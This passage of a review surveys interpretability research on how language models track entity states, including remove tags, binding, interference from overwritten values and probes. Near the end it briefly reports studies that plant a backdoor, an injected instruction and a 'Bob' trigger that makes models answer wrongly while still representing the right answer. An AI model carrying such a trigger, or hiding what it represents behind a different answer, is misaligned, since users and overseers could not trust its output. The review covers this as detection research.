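| Box number in the final sentence | CodeLlama 13B | 77 | 36 | 9 |
| Box number in each instruction | CodeLlama 13B | 88 | 29 | 13 |
| Box number in each instruction | Llama 70B | 85 | 51 | 15 |

The last two rows test whether the models update a box as they read. In "Put the watch into Box 1", the box number comes last, so the vector there could combine the new watch with the peach from the description. For every 100 objects that were in the box at that point, CodeLlama's probes found only 29 and wrongly marked about 194 others. Just before the answer, they found 63 and wrongly marked about 48. The two accuracies, 88% and 89%, barely reflect this difference.

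The training procedure may account for some of the false alarms. Most objects are absent from any given box, so Tang and colleagues gave more weight to errors on the rarer "present" class, which pushes a probe towards marking too many objects as present. This weighting should also raise recall, which makes the 29% more surprising.

Tang and colleagues trained the instruction probes only on the last layer, since the probes at "the" had done best near the top. A model that updated each box with an associative scan should have finished by that layer. But it could have computed the contents in a middle layer and overwritten them before the last one, and these probes would have missed that. The results make it unlikely that either model keeps a running record of each box in an easily readable form, but they don't rule out one that is harder to read.

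### No sign of one update per layer

The model could still apply the updates one by one at the final token, using a different layer for each. Box 1 in the opening example goes through three states: the peach, then the peach and the watch, then all three objects. If the model worked this way, the probe for each state should do best in a later layer than the probe for the state before it.

Tang and colleagues trained probes for the queried box's final state and all its earlier states. They found no sequential order among these states in CodeLlama or Llama-3.1-70B, and concluded that the models process the updates in parallel across layers.

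This is evidence against a chain with one update per layer, but less clearly against other methods with intermediate steps. A scan at the final token might first combine the two updates into "add the watch and the apple" and then apply them to the peach. A probe for earlier states wouldn't detect the combined update, because it isn't an earlier state of the box. Successive states also share most of their objects, which makes them harder for probes to tell apart.

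Tang and colleagues scored these probes only on texts that the model completed correctly. With this prompt and no empty boxes, CodeLlama completed fewer than 30% of the texts correctly at any number of updates, and 2.4% after seven. The texts it completed correctly may be unusually easy, and the probes can't show whether the model failed on the others because it missed an update, combined the updates wrongly, or had the right contents but didn't name them.

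### A put works like another description

A model that assembles the answer at the end has to find the objects that belong to Box 1. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) traced how Llama 7B does this when no object moves. Each text placed one object in each of seven lettered boxes, with statements such as "The apple is in Box F", and ended with a question about one of the boxes.

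They used *path patching*, which replaces only the information that one attention head passes to another. Starting from the answer and working backwards, they found four groups of heads. In the order in which they act, the groups do the following:

1. At the box's label in the description, Group D collects information about that clause.
2. At the same label in the question, Group C attends to the earlier label and copies this information.
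3. At the last token, Group B copies it from the label in the question.
4. Group A, also at the last token, uses it to attend to the right object and raise the score of that word.

The first three groups pass on the object's position in the text. Only the fourth group retrieves the word "apple" itself, directly from its token. When the output of every head outside the circuit was replaced with its average, the 72 heads in the four groups matched the full model's accuracy of 66%, while random sets of the same size scored zero.

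*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes a similar search in stories about what characters believe. The model first finds the position of the state that goes with a character and an object (a *binding lookback*), then uses that position to fetch the word for that state (an *answer lookback*). *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that models use position as one of several signals for such retrieval.

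Tang and colleagues then traced one circuit for objects in the opening description and another for objects that a put adds, to test whether both use the same mechanism. In CodeLlama, the description circuit had 106 heads and the put circuit had 118. In Gemma 2 2B, the two circuits shared many heads in Groups A and B but few in C and D. Swapping a group between the circuits mostly preserved its function, except for Group C.

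They also tested what the vectors at the last token carry. One pair of texts shows the idea:

- In the first text, the apple is in Box 1 and the jade in Box 2. Two instructions put the map into Box 3 and the photo into Box 1.
- In the second text, the cake is in Box 3 and the orange in Box 1. Two instructions put the pear into Box 1 and the pin into Box 3.

Both texts end by asking about Box 1. In the second text, the answer is the second object in the description and the first object in the instructions. If a vector patched from the second text into the first carries positions, the model should favour the jade and the map, which are in those positions in the first text. If the vector carries the objects themselves, the model should favour the orange and the pear, the answer to the second text.

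CodeLlama used positions around layers 15 to 25 and the objects' identities around layers 30 to 40. In both ranges, the directions that carried this information for objects introduced by a description overlapped strongly with those for objects added by a "Put" instruction. CodeLlama seems to process "Put the watch into Box 1" much like a second description, "The watch is in Box 1". It doesn't have to revise the peach's entry to add the watch. But a full answer needs both entries, and CodeLlama often lists the objects from only one.

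### How a removal reaches the answer

A removal requires an additional step, because the description of the removed object is still in the text. Tang and colleagues first examined CodeLlama's *logits*, the scores from which a model computes the probability of each possible next word. They compared the logit for "apple" with and without the sentence "Remove the apple from Box 0" when the apple and the cake were in Box 0. In a second comparison, both objects were in Box 1 and the instruction removed the apple from there, but the question was still about Box 0.

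The extra sentence raised the logits of most objects, including some removed ones. It raised the removed object's logit least, so that object fell in the ranking. The fall was larger when the object was removed from the queried box, but it also occurred when the object was removed from another box. Most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models in a wider comparison showed the same pattern, including Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. Tang and colleagues class these two as models without code pretraining, so training on code probably isn't the cause.

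Suppressing the apple in every box causes no errors in the ordinary boxes task, because there is only one object of each kind. Once the apple is removed from Box 0, no other box should contain one. Normal test questions therefore can't show whether a model removes an object from one box or from all seven.

#### Two places where a probe finds the tag

Tang and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 700 object-box pairs to locate the source of the suppression. Each probe classified the object as never having been in the box, being there now, or having been removed by an instruction. They call the internal signal for "removed" a *remove tag* and the signal for "there now" an *exist tag*. They trained one version of the probes on the vectors at the object's name and another on the vectors at the box number.

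Both versions did well around layers 5 to 10, with somewhat higher accuracy at the box number. Moves were the main source of error at the object's name. In "Move the apple in Box 1 to Box 2", neither box has been named by the word "apple", so it is still undetermined whether the apple is leaving or entering a given box. If a third of the operations are moves and the probe guesses right on half of them, its accuracy can't exceed 5/6, or about 83%. When Tang and colleagues left out the moves, the probe at the object's name was almost perfect.

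For each operation, they then took 100 single-operation texts that the model had answered correctly and used null-space projection to erase the signals one layer at a time.

| Signal | Where | Effect of erasing it in CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|
| Remove tag | Object's name | In early layers, the model names the removed object again |
| Remove tag | Box number | The removed object stays absent |
| Exist tag | Object's name | The added object disappears, but often the box's other objects do too |
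| Exist tag | Box number | In a few early layers, the added object disappears and the others remain |

In the second row, the probe finds information that the model doesn't appear to use. Tang and colleagues also tried erasing this tag across many layers at once, reversing it, and strengthening the exist tag in its place. None of these changes brought the removed object back. In Llama-3.1-70B, too, the effective remove tag was at the object's name and the effective exist tag was at the box number.

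A tag at the object's name tends to act on every box because of word order. In "Remove the apple from Box 0", "apple" comes before "Box 0", and a decoder-only transformer can't pass information backwards. The vector at "apple" can encode that an apple is being removed, but not which box the instruction will name. The model might look up the apple's location in the description, but this gives the wrong box if the instruction names a different one.

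The tag also seems to work differently from the signals that connect objects to boxes. If it marked a position, such as "the first object is gone", patching a removal from one text into another should suppress whatever object held that position in the second text. In 200 texts, this happened at most about 15% of the time. Position may still matter somewhat, because the suppression was stronger for boxes described near the queried one. That effect largely disappeared in CodeLlama with two worked examples in the prompt but remained in Gemma 2 9B. The mechanism may therefore depend on the prompt. Llama-3.1-70B also got its best results with two examples.

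#### What tag decay means

The probe's accuracy at the box number falls roughly in a straight line from earlier phrases to later ones, while its accuracy at the object's name stays much more stable. Tang and colleagues describe the fall as the tag weakening over a long context.

"Decay" here means that box numbers in later instructions carry a less readable tag from the start. A tag doesn't fade after the model has written it, because later text never changes the vector at an earlier token. A tag in the second instruction is therefore the same whether two or ten instructions follow. An early tag might still become harder for attention to find among many others, but that would be a separate problem.

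Tang and colleagues also checked whether each instruction carries forward the tags from previous ones. Suppose the apple is removed from Box 1 and then the banana from Box 2. If the model kept a running record, the apple's removal would be readable at the second instruction. A probe for such a record performed near chance (one third, with three possible answers). This agrees with the weak results for box contents at the instructions.

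#### Moves carry both tags

A sentence that describes a move works like a removal and a put combined. Erasing the remove tag at the object's name undoes the removal from the old box, and erasing the exist tag at the destination's number undoes the put into the new one.

A moved apple therefore has a remove tag that suppresses it everywhere and an exist tag that places it in Box 1. For the model to answer correctly, the exist tag has to outweigh the remove tag when the query is about Box 1 but not when it is about Box 0. The experiments don't show how the model sets this balance. They also don't show how it combines seven updates to one box, because the circuits and most of the interventions come from texts with a single relevant operation.

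In about 80% of the errors caused by erasing the exist tag at an object's name, the model named an object next to the correct one in the text. It usually still named the same number of objects as before. This suggests that separate mechanisms may determine how many objects the model names and which ones.

### Prompts that a global removal should break

If a removal applies to all boxes, it should cause predictable errors in texts that the ordinary task never includes. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three cases. The table gives an example of each in simplified wording:

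| Case | Text | Correct answer | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | Box 0 holds a pill and Box 3 a hat. Take the hat out of Box 0. What does Box 3 hold? | the hat | No hat |
| Two objects with the same name | Box 0 holds a pill, and Box 3 a jar and a pill. Take the pill out of Box 0. What does Box 3 hold? | the jar and the pill | Only the jar |
| Removed and put back | Box 0 holds an apple and Box 1 a peach. Take the peach out of Box 1, then put it into Box 0. What does Box 0 hold? | the apple and the peach | Only the apple |

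In the first case, no hat is in Box 0, so the instruction should have no effect. But a person might also read "Box 0" as a mistake for "Box 3" and answer that Box 3 is empty. In the other two cases, the correct answer is clear.

The next table gives the results in per cent. "Wrongly removed" is the share of texts where the model left out the object as the hypothesis predicts. "Repaired" is the share of those errors that disappeared when Tang and colleagues erased the remove tag at the object's name, at the single layer where this worked best.

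| Case | Model | Recall | Precision | Wrongly removed | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | CodeLlama 13B | 50 | 61 | 84 | 66 |
| | Llama 70B | 60 | 63 | 49 | 59 |
| Two objects with the same name | CodeLlama 13B | 69 | 85 | 56 | 73 |
| | Llama 70B | 75 | 85 | 27 | 74 |
| Removed and put back | CodeLlama 13B | 61 | 85 | 62 | 24 |
| | Llama 70B | 99 | 97 | 1 | 50 |

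CodeLlama makes the predicted error in more than half of the texts in every case. These rates alone are weaker evidence than they seem, because CodeLlama often leaves objects out of its answers even without a removal. The repairs are stronger evidence, because in the first two cases, erasing the tag's signal at one word brings the missing object back in 59% to 74% of the errors. The tag was therefore causing many of them.

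These repairs also help identify the kind of error. When two boxes each hold a pill, the contents of Box 3 never change, so the opening description already gives the correct state. The model can still retrieve the pill once the tag is gone. The information was still available, which makes this closer to a readout failure than to an uncomputed state, although Tang and colleagues didn't probe the final token on these errors to confirm it.

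Putting an object back is different because the correct answer depends on the order of the two instructions. If the text had instead put the peach into Box 0 and then removed it, the peach would not be in the box. Erasing the remove tag repaired only 24% of CodeLlama's errors, and Tang and colleagues suggest that the model also fails to order the operations when it combines them. If they are right, most of these errors occur because the model never computed the correct state.

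Llama-3.1-70B makes this error in only about three of the 300 texts, so its 50% repair rate means very little. But it still wrongly removes the hat in 49% of texts and the pill in 27%. The global effect of a removal therefore isn't limited to the weaker model, although in the larger one a later put usually takes priority.

The repair isn't a general remedy, because it relies on picking the best layer after the fact and applies only to texts where the model has already made the error. Erasing remove tags in every text would bring back objects that the instructions really did remove.

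More frequent removals probably don't explain the whole decline in accuracy either. Tang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between how strongly CodeLlama suppressed a removed object and whether it answered correctly, so they infer that most ordinary errors after a removal have another cause.

### Independent evidence from swaps

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reached a similar conclusion using an update that doesn't name the objects. For example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. After the items in Boxes R and S are swapped, the model has to say what Box R contains. They tested two Gemma and two Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters.

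The model seems to use the swap to switch its lookup from Box R to Box S, and then to retrieve the sock from the opening description. In the patching experiments, information about the sock travelled directly from its original mention to the answer, while information about the boxes passed through the swap instruction. If the model had rewritten the scene after the swap, the sock should have become attached to Box R at that point, and the answer should have come from there.

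In a further test, replacing the vector at the full stop after the swap had a limited effect, and only for the box that the instruction referred to. Replacing the vector at the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect, for questions about all three boxes. Some information about the swap is therefore available before the question, but the model mostly computes the result afterwards.

In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to get 89% of the questions right. The full model scored 100%, and random sets of 38 heads scored 34%, about the level of guessing among three objects. To find out what one group of these heads does, Oh and Demberg copied only the group's attention pattern from a second text into the original run. In one test, the second text described Box S before Box R, so its answer was the first object described instead of the second. Copying the pattern raised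 the logit of "rabbit", the first object in the original text, by 6.79. In a control test, the second text kept the boxes and the swap but used other objects, and copying the pattern raised the logit of its object "egg" by only 0.26. This group's attention pattern therefore selected a position in the text and did not carry the object itself.

The models differ in how they make this choice. An attention head compares a *query* vector at the current token with a *key* vector at each earlier one. Changing the position signal in the queries redirected the heads' attention in 47% of cases in Gemma 2 9B, but in only 1% and 6% of cases in the two Llama models. Changing it in the keys redirected attention in about a third of cases in all three models. These results support the view that the models share a strategy of looking things up at the end, but not that they all use the same circuit.

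Oh and Demberg tested one relevant swap, sometimes with a distractor swap, and no puts or removals. Some models still do well with one swap, as Llama 3 70B did in the HandSwap test before it failed on longer sequences. A second swap can require a second redirection that depends on the first. If the text swaps the contents of Boxes R and S and then those of S and T, a model looking for the contents of Box T has to trace them back to S and then to R, where the rabbit started. It is still unknown how these models handle such a search, and their difficulty may begin with the second redirection.

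### Tag decay as an explanation of chain-of-thought

Tang and colleagues suggest that tag decay may explain why writing out intermediate states often improves a model's answers. On their account, chain-of-thought breaks a long problem into shorter stretches, so the model has to maintain its tags over less text. Their abstract presents this as a hypothesis, and none of their experiments measures tags while a model writes out its reasoning.

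The hypothesis also fits their own results poorly. The remove tag that weakens in later phrases is at the box number, where erasing it has no effect on the answer, so its weakening can't explain errors in removals. The model uses the tag at the object's name, which stays fairly stable, and erasing that tag works about equally well wherever the instruction occurs.

The exist tag is a better candidate, because the model uses it at the box number. But the success of erasing it is lowest in the middle of the text, instead of falling steadily towards the end. A direct test would compare the tags in the same scenario with and without written steps, and check whether stronger tags account for the additional correct answers. Even if the tags didn't change, written steps could help by giving the model a recent sentence to copy the box's current contents from.

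## Interference from more entities and from overwritten values

More updates usually bring more entities, more irrelevant statements and more outdated values, and an experiment can separate these by varying one at a time. Each of these three texts has six lines and ends by asking what colour the door is:

| Line | No old values | Two old values | Four old values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gate is red. | The gate is red. | The gate is red. |
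| 2 | The street is quiet. | The street is quiet. | The door is black. |
| 3 | It rained on Monday. | The door is blue. | The door is blue. |
| 4 | The bus was late. | The bus was late. | The door is grey. |
| 5 | Lunch is at noon. | The door is white. | The door is white. |
| 6 | The door is green. | The door is green. | The door is green. |

The last line always gives the answer, and the first five lines don't affect it. The length, the number of coloured things and the distance from the answer to the question also stay the same. Only the number of old door colours rises, so any consistent drop in accuracy from left to right must come from the old values. To test the effect of more entities instead, an experimenter could replace filler lines in the first text with "The fence is blue" and "The roof is white".

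Unlike a removal, an overwrite such as "The door is white" doesn't mention the old value, so none of its words could carry a remove tag. The model has to pick the latest of several statements that were all true when they appeared.

### The order signal

To answer a question about one entity among several, a model must internally link each entity to its attribute. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model labels the pairs by their order. In their account, the vectors for the first entity and its attribute share one label, those for the second pair share another, and the labels don't depend on the words. The model then answers a question about an entity by retrieving the attribute with the matching label.

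In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found such an order signal in a small subspace of the model's vectors. When they shifted the vectors along one direction in this subspace, the model answered with a different entity's attribute, so the signal influences the answer. But *Mixing Mechanisms* reports that with seven pairs, order alone predicted the effects of such interventions poorly.

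### Retrieval with twenty entities

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger used lists of up to 20 groups of entities to find out what else models rely on. They tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A shorter pair of texts shows the method:

- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

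They copied the vector at the last token of the second text into the first, just before the layer where the model retrieves its answer. The new answer depends on the kind of information that the vector carries:

| Mechanism | Information in the copied vector | Answer to the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second clause | jam |
| Lexical | The clause about Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" | pie |
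| None of these | | tea |

The reflexive mechanism is necessary because of word order. In "Tim loves tea", "tea" comes after "Tim", so the vector at "Tim" can't contain it, and a model asked who loves tea can't search for a name marked with that word. Instead, it can use a pointer at "tea" that leads back to "Tim". The model still has to follow the pointer to get the answer. Copying in a pointer to a word that didn't occur in the first text didn't make the model give that word, but copying the vector one layer later did.

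With 20 groups, the answer depended almost entirely on position for the first and last groups. For the middle groups, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many others came from groups close to the right position. Models relied mainly on lexical pointers in the middle if the answer was the last entity in its clause, and on reflexive pointers if it was the first. The format of a boxes task may therefore affect how models find the contents. For a question about Box 1, "Box 1 contains the apple" should favour a lexical pointer, while "The apple is in Box 1" should favour a reflexive one.

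Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score of the candidate answer in group *i*:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

The first term is a bell curve around the group *i<sub>P</sub>* that the positional signal indicates. Its width σ is greatest for middle positions. The other two terms each raise the score of a single group, *i<sub>L</sub>* or *i<sub>R</sub>*. The formula's predictions for Gemma 2 2B had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula that used only an exact position scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from giving all 20 groups the same probability.

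The number of entities matters separately from length. When the researchers padded shorter lists with neutral sentences to the length of the 20-group list, the results still depended mainly on the number of groups. But about 10,000 tokens of filler weakened lexical pointers and almost eliminated the positional signal for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

A blurred order signal is a case of weak binding, in which the attribute is still in the text but the model can locate it less precisely. This needn't cause an error, because the other two mechanisms can compensate. In a related experiment, Gemma 2 2B was 98% accurate before the researchers blocked any attention. The results therefore show that the order signal is least reliable in the middle, but not that the model's answers are least accurate there. The results are consistent with the errors that Tang and colleagues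 caused by erasing exist tags, where the model usually named an object next to the correct one.

To test weak binding directly, an experimenter would have to start from wrong answers about middle entities. The experimenter could then copy in the last-token vector from a short text with the same pair and question. If this corrects the answer, the clause was intact and the pointer to it was too weak. If only replacing the vectors at the clause helps, the model had bound the pair poorly there.

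### Irrelevant text between the value and the question

Filler can cause errors even with very few entities. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) set one variable to "apple" and a second to "banana", with filler after each, and asked for the first variable's value. Neither value was overwritten. With 1,024 filler tokens in each gap, Qwen2.5-3B got none of 400 questions right. Guessing among the roughly 50 candidates would have got about eight right, so the model must have systematically preferred other answers. Karim and colleagues attribute many such errors to a bias towards recent values.

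With the correct pair restated every 128 tokens, the same model got 399 right. A fresh copy would help whether the value was missing, weakly bound or outcompeted, so this result doesn't identify the cause. But with 256 filler tokens, a probe found the correct value in the final layer on 74% of the wrong answers, against 2% by chance, so the value usually wasn't missing.

### Proactive interference

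Psychologists call it *proactive interference* when earlier learning makes newer information harder to recall. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested language models for it with a stream of entries such as "tools: hammer" and "landform: dune". The stream gave each of 46 variables between 3 and 400 values in mixed order. The model then had to report the last value of every variable.

Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of values, so each doubling lowered accuracy by a similar number of percentage points. With one exception, the mid-sized models went from perfect accuracy to 0% at 400 values, while the largest models were still relatively accurate. When the entries came in strict sequence instead of mixed order, accuracy stayed near 100% up to some number of values and then dropped abruptly.

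The typical errors changed as the number of values grew. With few values, models tended to answer with one from just before the last. With more values, the wrong answers came from earlier in the text. With the most values, models increasingly gave values that had never appeared in the text, along with some of the earliest ones.

These results don't isolate overwriting, because the stream also grew from 46 × 3 = 138 entries to 46 × 400 = 18,400. In another test, Wang and Sun kept the length constant but varied how many variables the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was almost perfect with two variables and below 5% with 46. Neither length nor the number of old values can explain this drop on its own, because both stayed the same.

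Instructions to forget earlier values raised accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 values per variable, and errors then clustered just before the instruction. A fake exchange inserted 120 updates before the end worked better. In it, the user asked for the current values, the assistant gave made-up ones, and the user started a new task. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well on 150 values as it had on 30 to 45 without it. The last values were the same in both cases, so for many of the errors, the model could still have retrieved the correct value.

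### Replications in 2026

The effect also appears in short texts. In *Compress and Forget*, Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati (2026) repeatedly changed one attribute of one person, such as their mood, in prompts of at most a few hundred tokens. Qwen2.5-7B named the latest value 81.0% of the time after 64 values, Mistral-7B 44.0% after 16 and Phi-3.5-mini 61.8% after 8. Storing the weights in 4 bits lowered these scores to 68.3%, 37.4% and 54.0%. 4-bit storage may also have lowered the accuracy of Tang and colleagues' Llama-3.1-70B somewhat, though the boxes task is different.

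Chattaraj and Raj (2026) asked 39 models for either the first or the last value of a variable in the same streams (*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*). With three values per variable, accuracy averaged about 94% for both. With 300 values, it fell to 25% for the first and 3% for the last. The first value is much further from the question, so neither length nor distance can explain why the last value was harder to retrieve.

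The replications differ on which old values models return instead of the latest one. In Chattaraj and Raj's data, 56% of the last-value errors were earlier values of the right variable, and another 43% were missing answers. But at low counts, the earlier values came mostly from the beginning of the sequence, whereas Wang and Sun saw recent ones. Only 0.2% of the errors were values that had never appeared, so Chattaraj and Raj also didn't replicate the invented answers that Wang and Sun describe at high counts.

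The evidence on model size is also mixed. Wang and Sun found that size class significantly predicted resistance to interference among 30 open models, while context window length didn't. Together they explained 26% of the variation. In Chattaraj and Raj's larger sample, size explained 6%, which wasn't statistically significant. Many of the sizes they used are estimates for closed models, and they list GPT-5 nano with as many parameters as GPT-5. However, the same sizes explained 49% of the variation in recall of first values, so poor estimates may not fully explain the weak result for interference.

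### Overwriting at constant length

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison in the door example on a larger scale, with up to 320 lines of text. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect when no line overwrote the queried variable and got worse as old values of that variable replaced unrelated lines. In 331 of its 333 errors, the model answered with an old value of the right variable. When there were eight old values, 44% of these answers were the most recent old value, compared with 12.5% if the model had picked among the eight at random.

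Larger models handled more overwriting, but Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o still made errors with 64 old values. All three answered correctly on every matching text that had no overwriting. With 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an outdated answer to 32 of 36 questions even when it wrote brief reasoning first, while GPT-5 and Gemini got all 36 right.

Guo and colleagues explain the effect with a model of a single attention layer, which copies each value with a probability equal to its share of attention. Suppose the current value's attention score is higher than that of each of *k* old values by the same margin Δ. If the layer copies one of these values, the probability that it is the current one is

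$$P = \frac{1}{1 + k\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

With Δ = 3, the current value gets about 20 times as much attention as any single old value, but the old values can still win together:

| Old values | 0 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the current value, % | 100 | 91 | 83 | 56 | 24 | 7 |

Filler lines reduce the attention on all the values but don't change the odds between them. The formula gives an S-shaped curve with a nearly straight middle when plotted against the logarithm of *k*, much like Wang and Sun's results.

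The formula has a weakness, because language models in these tests usually output the most probable word instead of drawing one at random. They would then always output the current value, since no single old value gets as much attention. But if the scores vary from text to text, each additional old value makes it more likely that one of them scores highest, which can produce a similar curve.

Position encoding doesn't guarantee that the latest value gets the highest attention score. With RoPE, the score is a sum of waves that depend on distance. For a single wave with a period of 10 tokens, a current value 1 token back can be favoured 6 to 1 over an old value 5 tokens back. After five more tokens, the distances are 6 and 10, and the old value is favoured 6 to 1. Real models add up many waves and can favour recent values if they learn to do so.

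### Missing, weakly bound or outcompeted

In most of these errors, the model probably still encodes the current value. Guo and colleagues probed the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B when it wrongly answered with an old value. The probe gave the current value an average probability of 85%, compared with 3% to 6% when they shuffled the labels.

To test whether errors came from weak binding or from competition between values, they took 120 texts that Qwen had answered wrongly and renamed the variable in the old assignments, so that the same values no longer competed. Qwen then answered correctly. They next copied key vectors from the successful run into the failed one. New keys at the old values closed 49% of the gap between the two runs' preferences for the current value. New keys at the current value moved the preference a further 21% towards the old value, though they should have helped if the current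 value had been bound too weakly. In Qwen, the old values therefore seem to outcompete a current value that is adequately bound.

The pattern may differ in other models. In the small Pythia-160M, a better key at the current value corrected 93% of the errors when the question followed immediately, but only 9% when the rest of the dialogue, including another mention of the old value, came before the question. In Qwen, the share of attention on old values was also 19 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was about one point and could have been due to chance.

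Errors in the boxes task are harder to diagnose because the text rarely states a box's current contents directly. When Guo and colleagues rescored wrong answers from Kim and Schuster's task, 26% exactly matched an earlier state of the queried box. Suppose a model still lists the jar in Box 2 after the instruction to remove it. The old contents may have interfered with retrieving the new ones, or the model may never have applied the removal. Blocking attention to the jar in the opening description wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because even a model that had ignored the removal would then omit the jar. A probe at the final token could help if it can distinguish a box that still holds the jar from one that no longer does.

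## States that can be decoded but do not govern the answer

In many overwriting errors, a probe could still find the current value even though the model had answered with an old one. In 2022, *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* suggested that a similar mismatch between probes and predictions arose either because the models weren't capturing the state or because they weren't using it. Only the second would be a readout failure, and showing it requires both a probe that finds the correct state when the model answers wrongly and an intervention.

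### Finding the place but not the answer

*Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models that fail to retrieve a fact have still located it. In the first task, the prompt lists 100 pairs of random 128-bit identifiers, and the model must complete one of the pairs. In the second, it must answer a question from 30 documents, only one of which contains the answer. The target appeared at 11 different positions, with 10,000 prompts for each. A linear probe at each layer predicted the target's position from the vector at the last token. Guessing would be right 9% of the time.

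With identifiers, the probe at the best layer was almost perfect. In both tasks, the best probe was more accurate than the model's own answers at every position. The main results are for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and Gemma 7B showed the same pattern.

Lu and colleagues report that the probe also succeeds when the model answers wrongly, and for the identifiers this follows from the average accuracies. If the probe is right on 99% of prompts and the model on 80%, the probe must be right on at least 95% of the prompts that the model gets wrong. The probe is also unlikely to have done the search itself. Because the identifiers are random, locating the pair requires comparing the identifier in the question with those in the list, and the model's attention has to do that.

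But the probe finds a value's location, not the value itself. In the circuit that Prakash and colleagues traced, three groups of attention heads pass on a position before a fourth fetches the word there. A model could locate the position but fail to fetch the word, and the probe would still succeed. The two scores also measure tasks of very different difficulty, since the probe chooses among 11 positions while the model must write 32 hexadecimal digits without a mistake. Lu and colleagues themselves caution that a model may know a document's location and still fail to use its content in an answer.

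The model may also identify the document's location too late to use it. In further tests with 35 to 50 documents, the model answered correctly less often for positions where the probe did best at a later layer. If the model finds a document only in a high layer, few layers remain to fetch its content. But a weak match between question and document could cause both the delay and the error. Lu and colleagues did not change any vectors, so their results can't separate these explanations.

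### Extracting facts from the passage

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, decoded whole statements instead of positions. Given "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", their method should return LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru). It has two steps:

1. Separate probes look for names, countries, occupations and foods at each token. Each probe has one direction per word and picks the word whose direction best matches the vector, or "none" if no match passes a threshold.
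2. A similarity score then links each country, occupation or food to a name. The score uses the *binding subspace*, a set of directions in which the vectors of linked words resemble each other.

An ordinary probe can only test for statements the researcher thought of in advance. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence (2025)* says the two-step method eases this limit somewhat, because it builds statements from parts.

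Feng and colleagues tested Tulu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. They trained the probes on simple templates that give six facts about two people, then tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. They scored the results with the Jaccard index, the number of statements in both the extracted and the true set divided by the number in either. The probes' scores came within 10% of those from asking the model directly. A method that found all six attributes but linked them to the two people at random would average about 0.36.

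Feng and colleagues then created three situations in which the model's answers contradicted the passage: an injected instruction in the prompt, a backdoor from training, and gender bias. In all three, the statements the probe extracted were more faithful to the passage than the model's answers. They also report that the binding subspace causally affects which words the model treats as linked, which is evidence that the model uses the decoded structure.

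The result from Feng and colleagues is weaker evidence about changing states, because each passage gives a fact once and nothing overwrites it. They leave state changes to future work. The architecture may also explain part of the result. If a misleading instruction comes after the passage, it can't affect the vectors at the passage's words, so a probe there has to give the same output with or without the instruction. In that case, the correct links were available for attention to read, but they may never have reached the token where the model answers.

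In an earlier paper, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer wrongly whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". Linear probes could usually still recover the right answer, especially from the middle layers. A model can therefore represent one answer and output another, but because these models were trained to do so, the results reveal little about how often this happens in ordinary state tracking.

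### An agent in a maze

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for the same gap in actions. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b had to move through a 9 × 9 grid, collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The prompt left out earlier moves but showed the current grid and whether the agent had the key at every step, so the model never had to combine a chain of updates.

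The probes read three tokens at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and the last three tokens of the reasoning, just before the action. The probe for position had a hidden layer, while those for the key and the door were linear. The test used only states that were missing from the probes' training data. The figures are percentages correct, and the last column assumes even guessing over the two options or the 39 open cells:

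| | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the key | 100.0 | 89.5 | 50 |
| Door is open | 100.0 | 88.6 | 50 |
| Exact position | 34.8 | 13.1 | 2.6 |
| Within one cell | 95.5 | 60.8 | at most 13 |
| Within two cells | 99.0 | 83.5 | at most 33 |

Before reasoning, the probe's prediction is nearly always in the right neighbourhood, though it is often an adjacent cell instead of the correct one. After reasoning, the prediction is much less likely to be even that close.

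The model may still have access to its position after this fall, because the vectors at the words of the prompt stay the same while it reasons, and later tokens can attend to them. But the probe reads different tokens as the reasoning proceeds. By the end of a reasoning text, typically about 1,500 tokens long, the last few tokens may carry little information about position because the model no longer needs it there. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning to force a choice and found that the preferred action had usually settled about halfway through. The wording just before an action also varies more than the end of a fixed prompt, which could make the position harder for a probe to decode.

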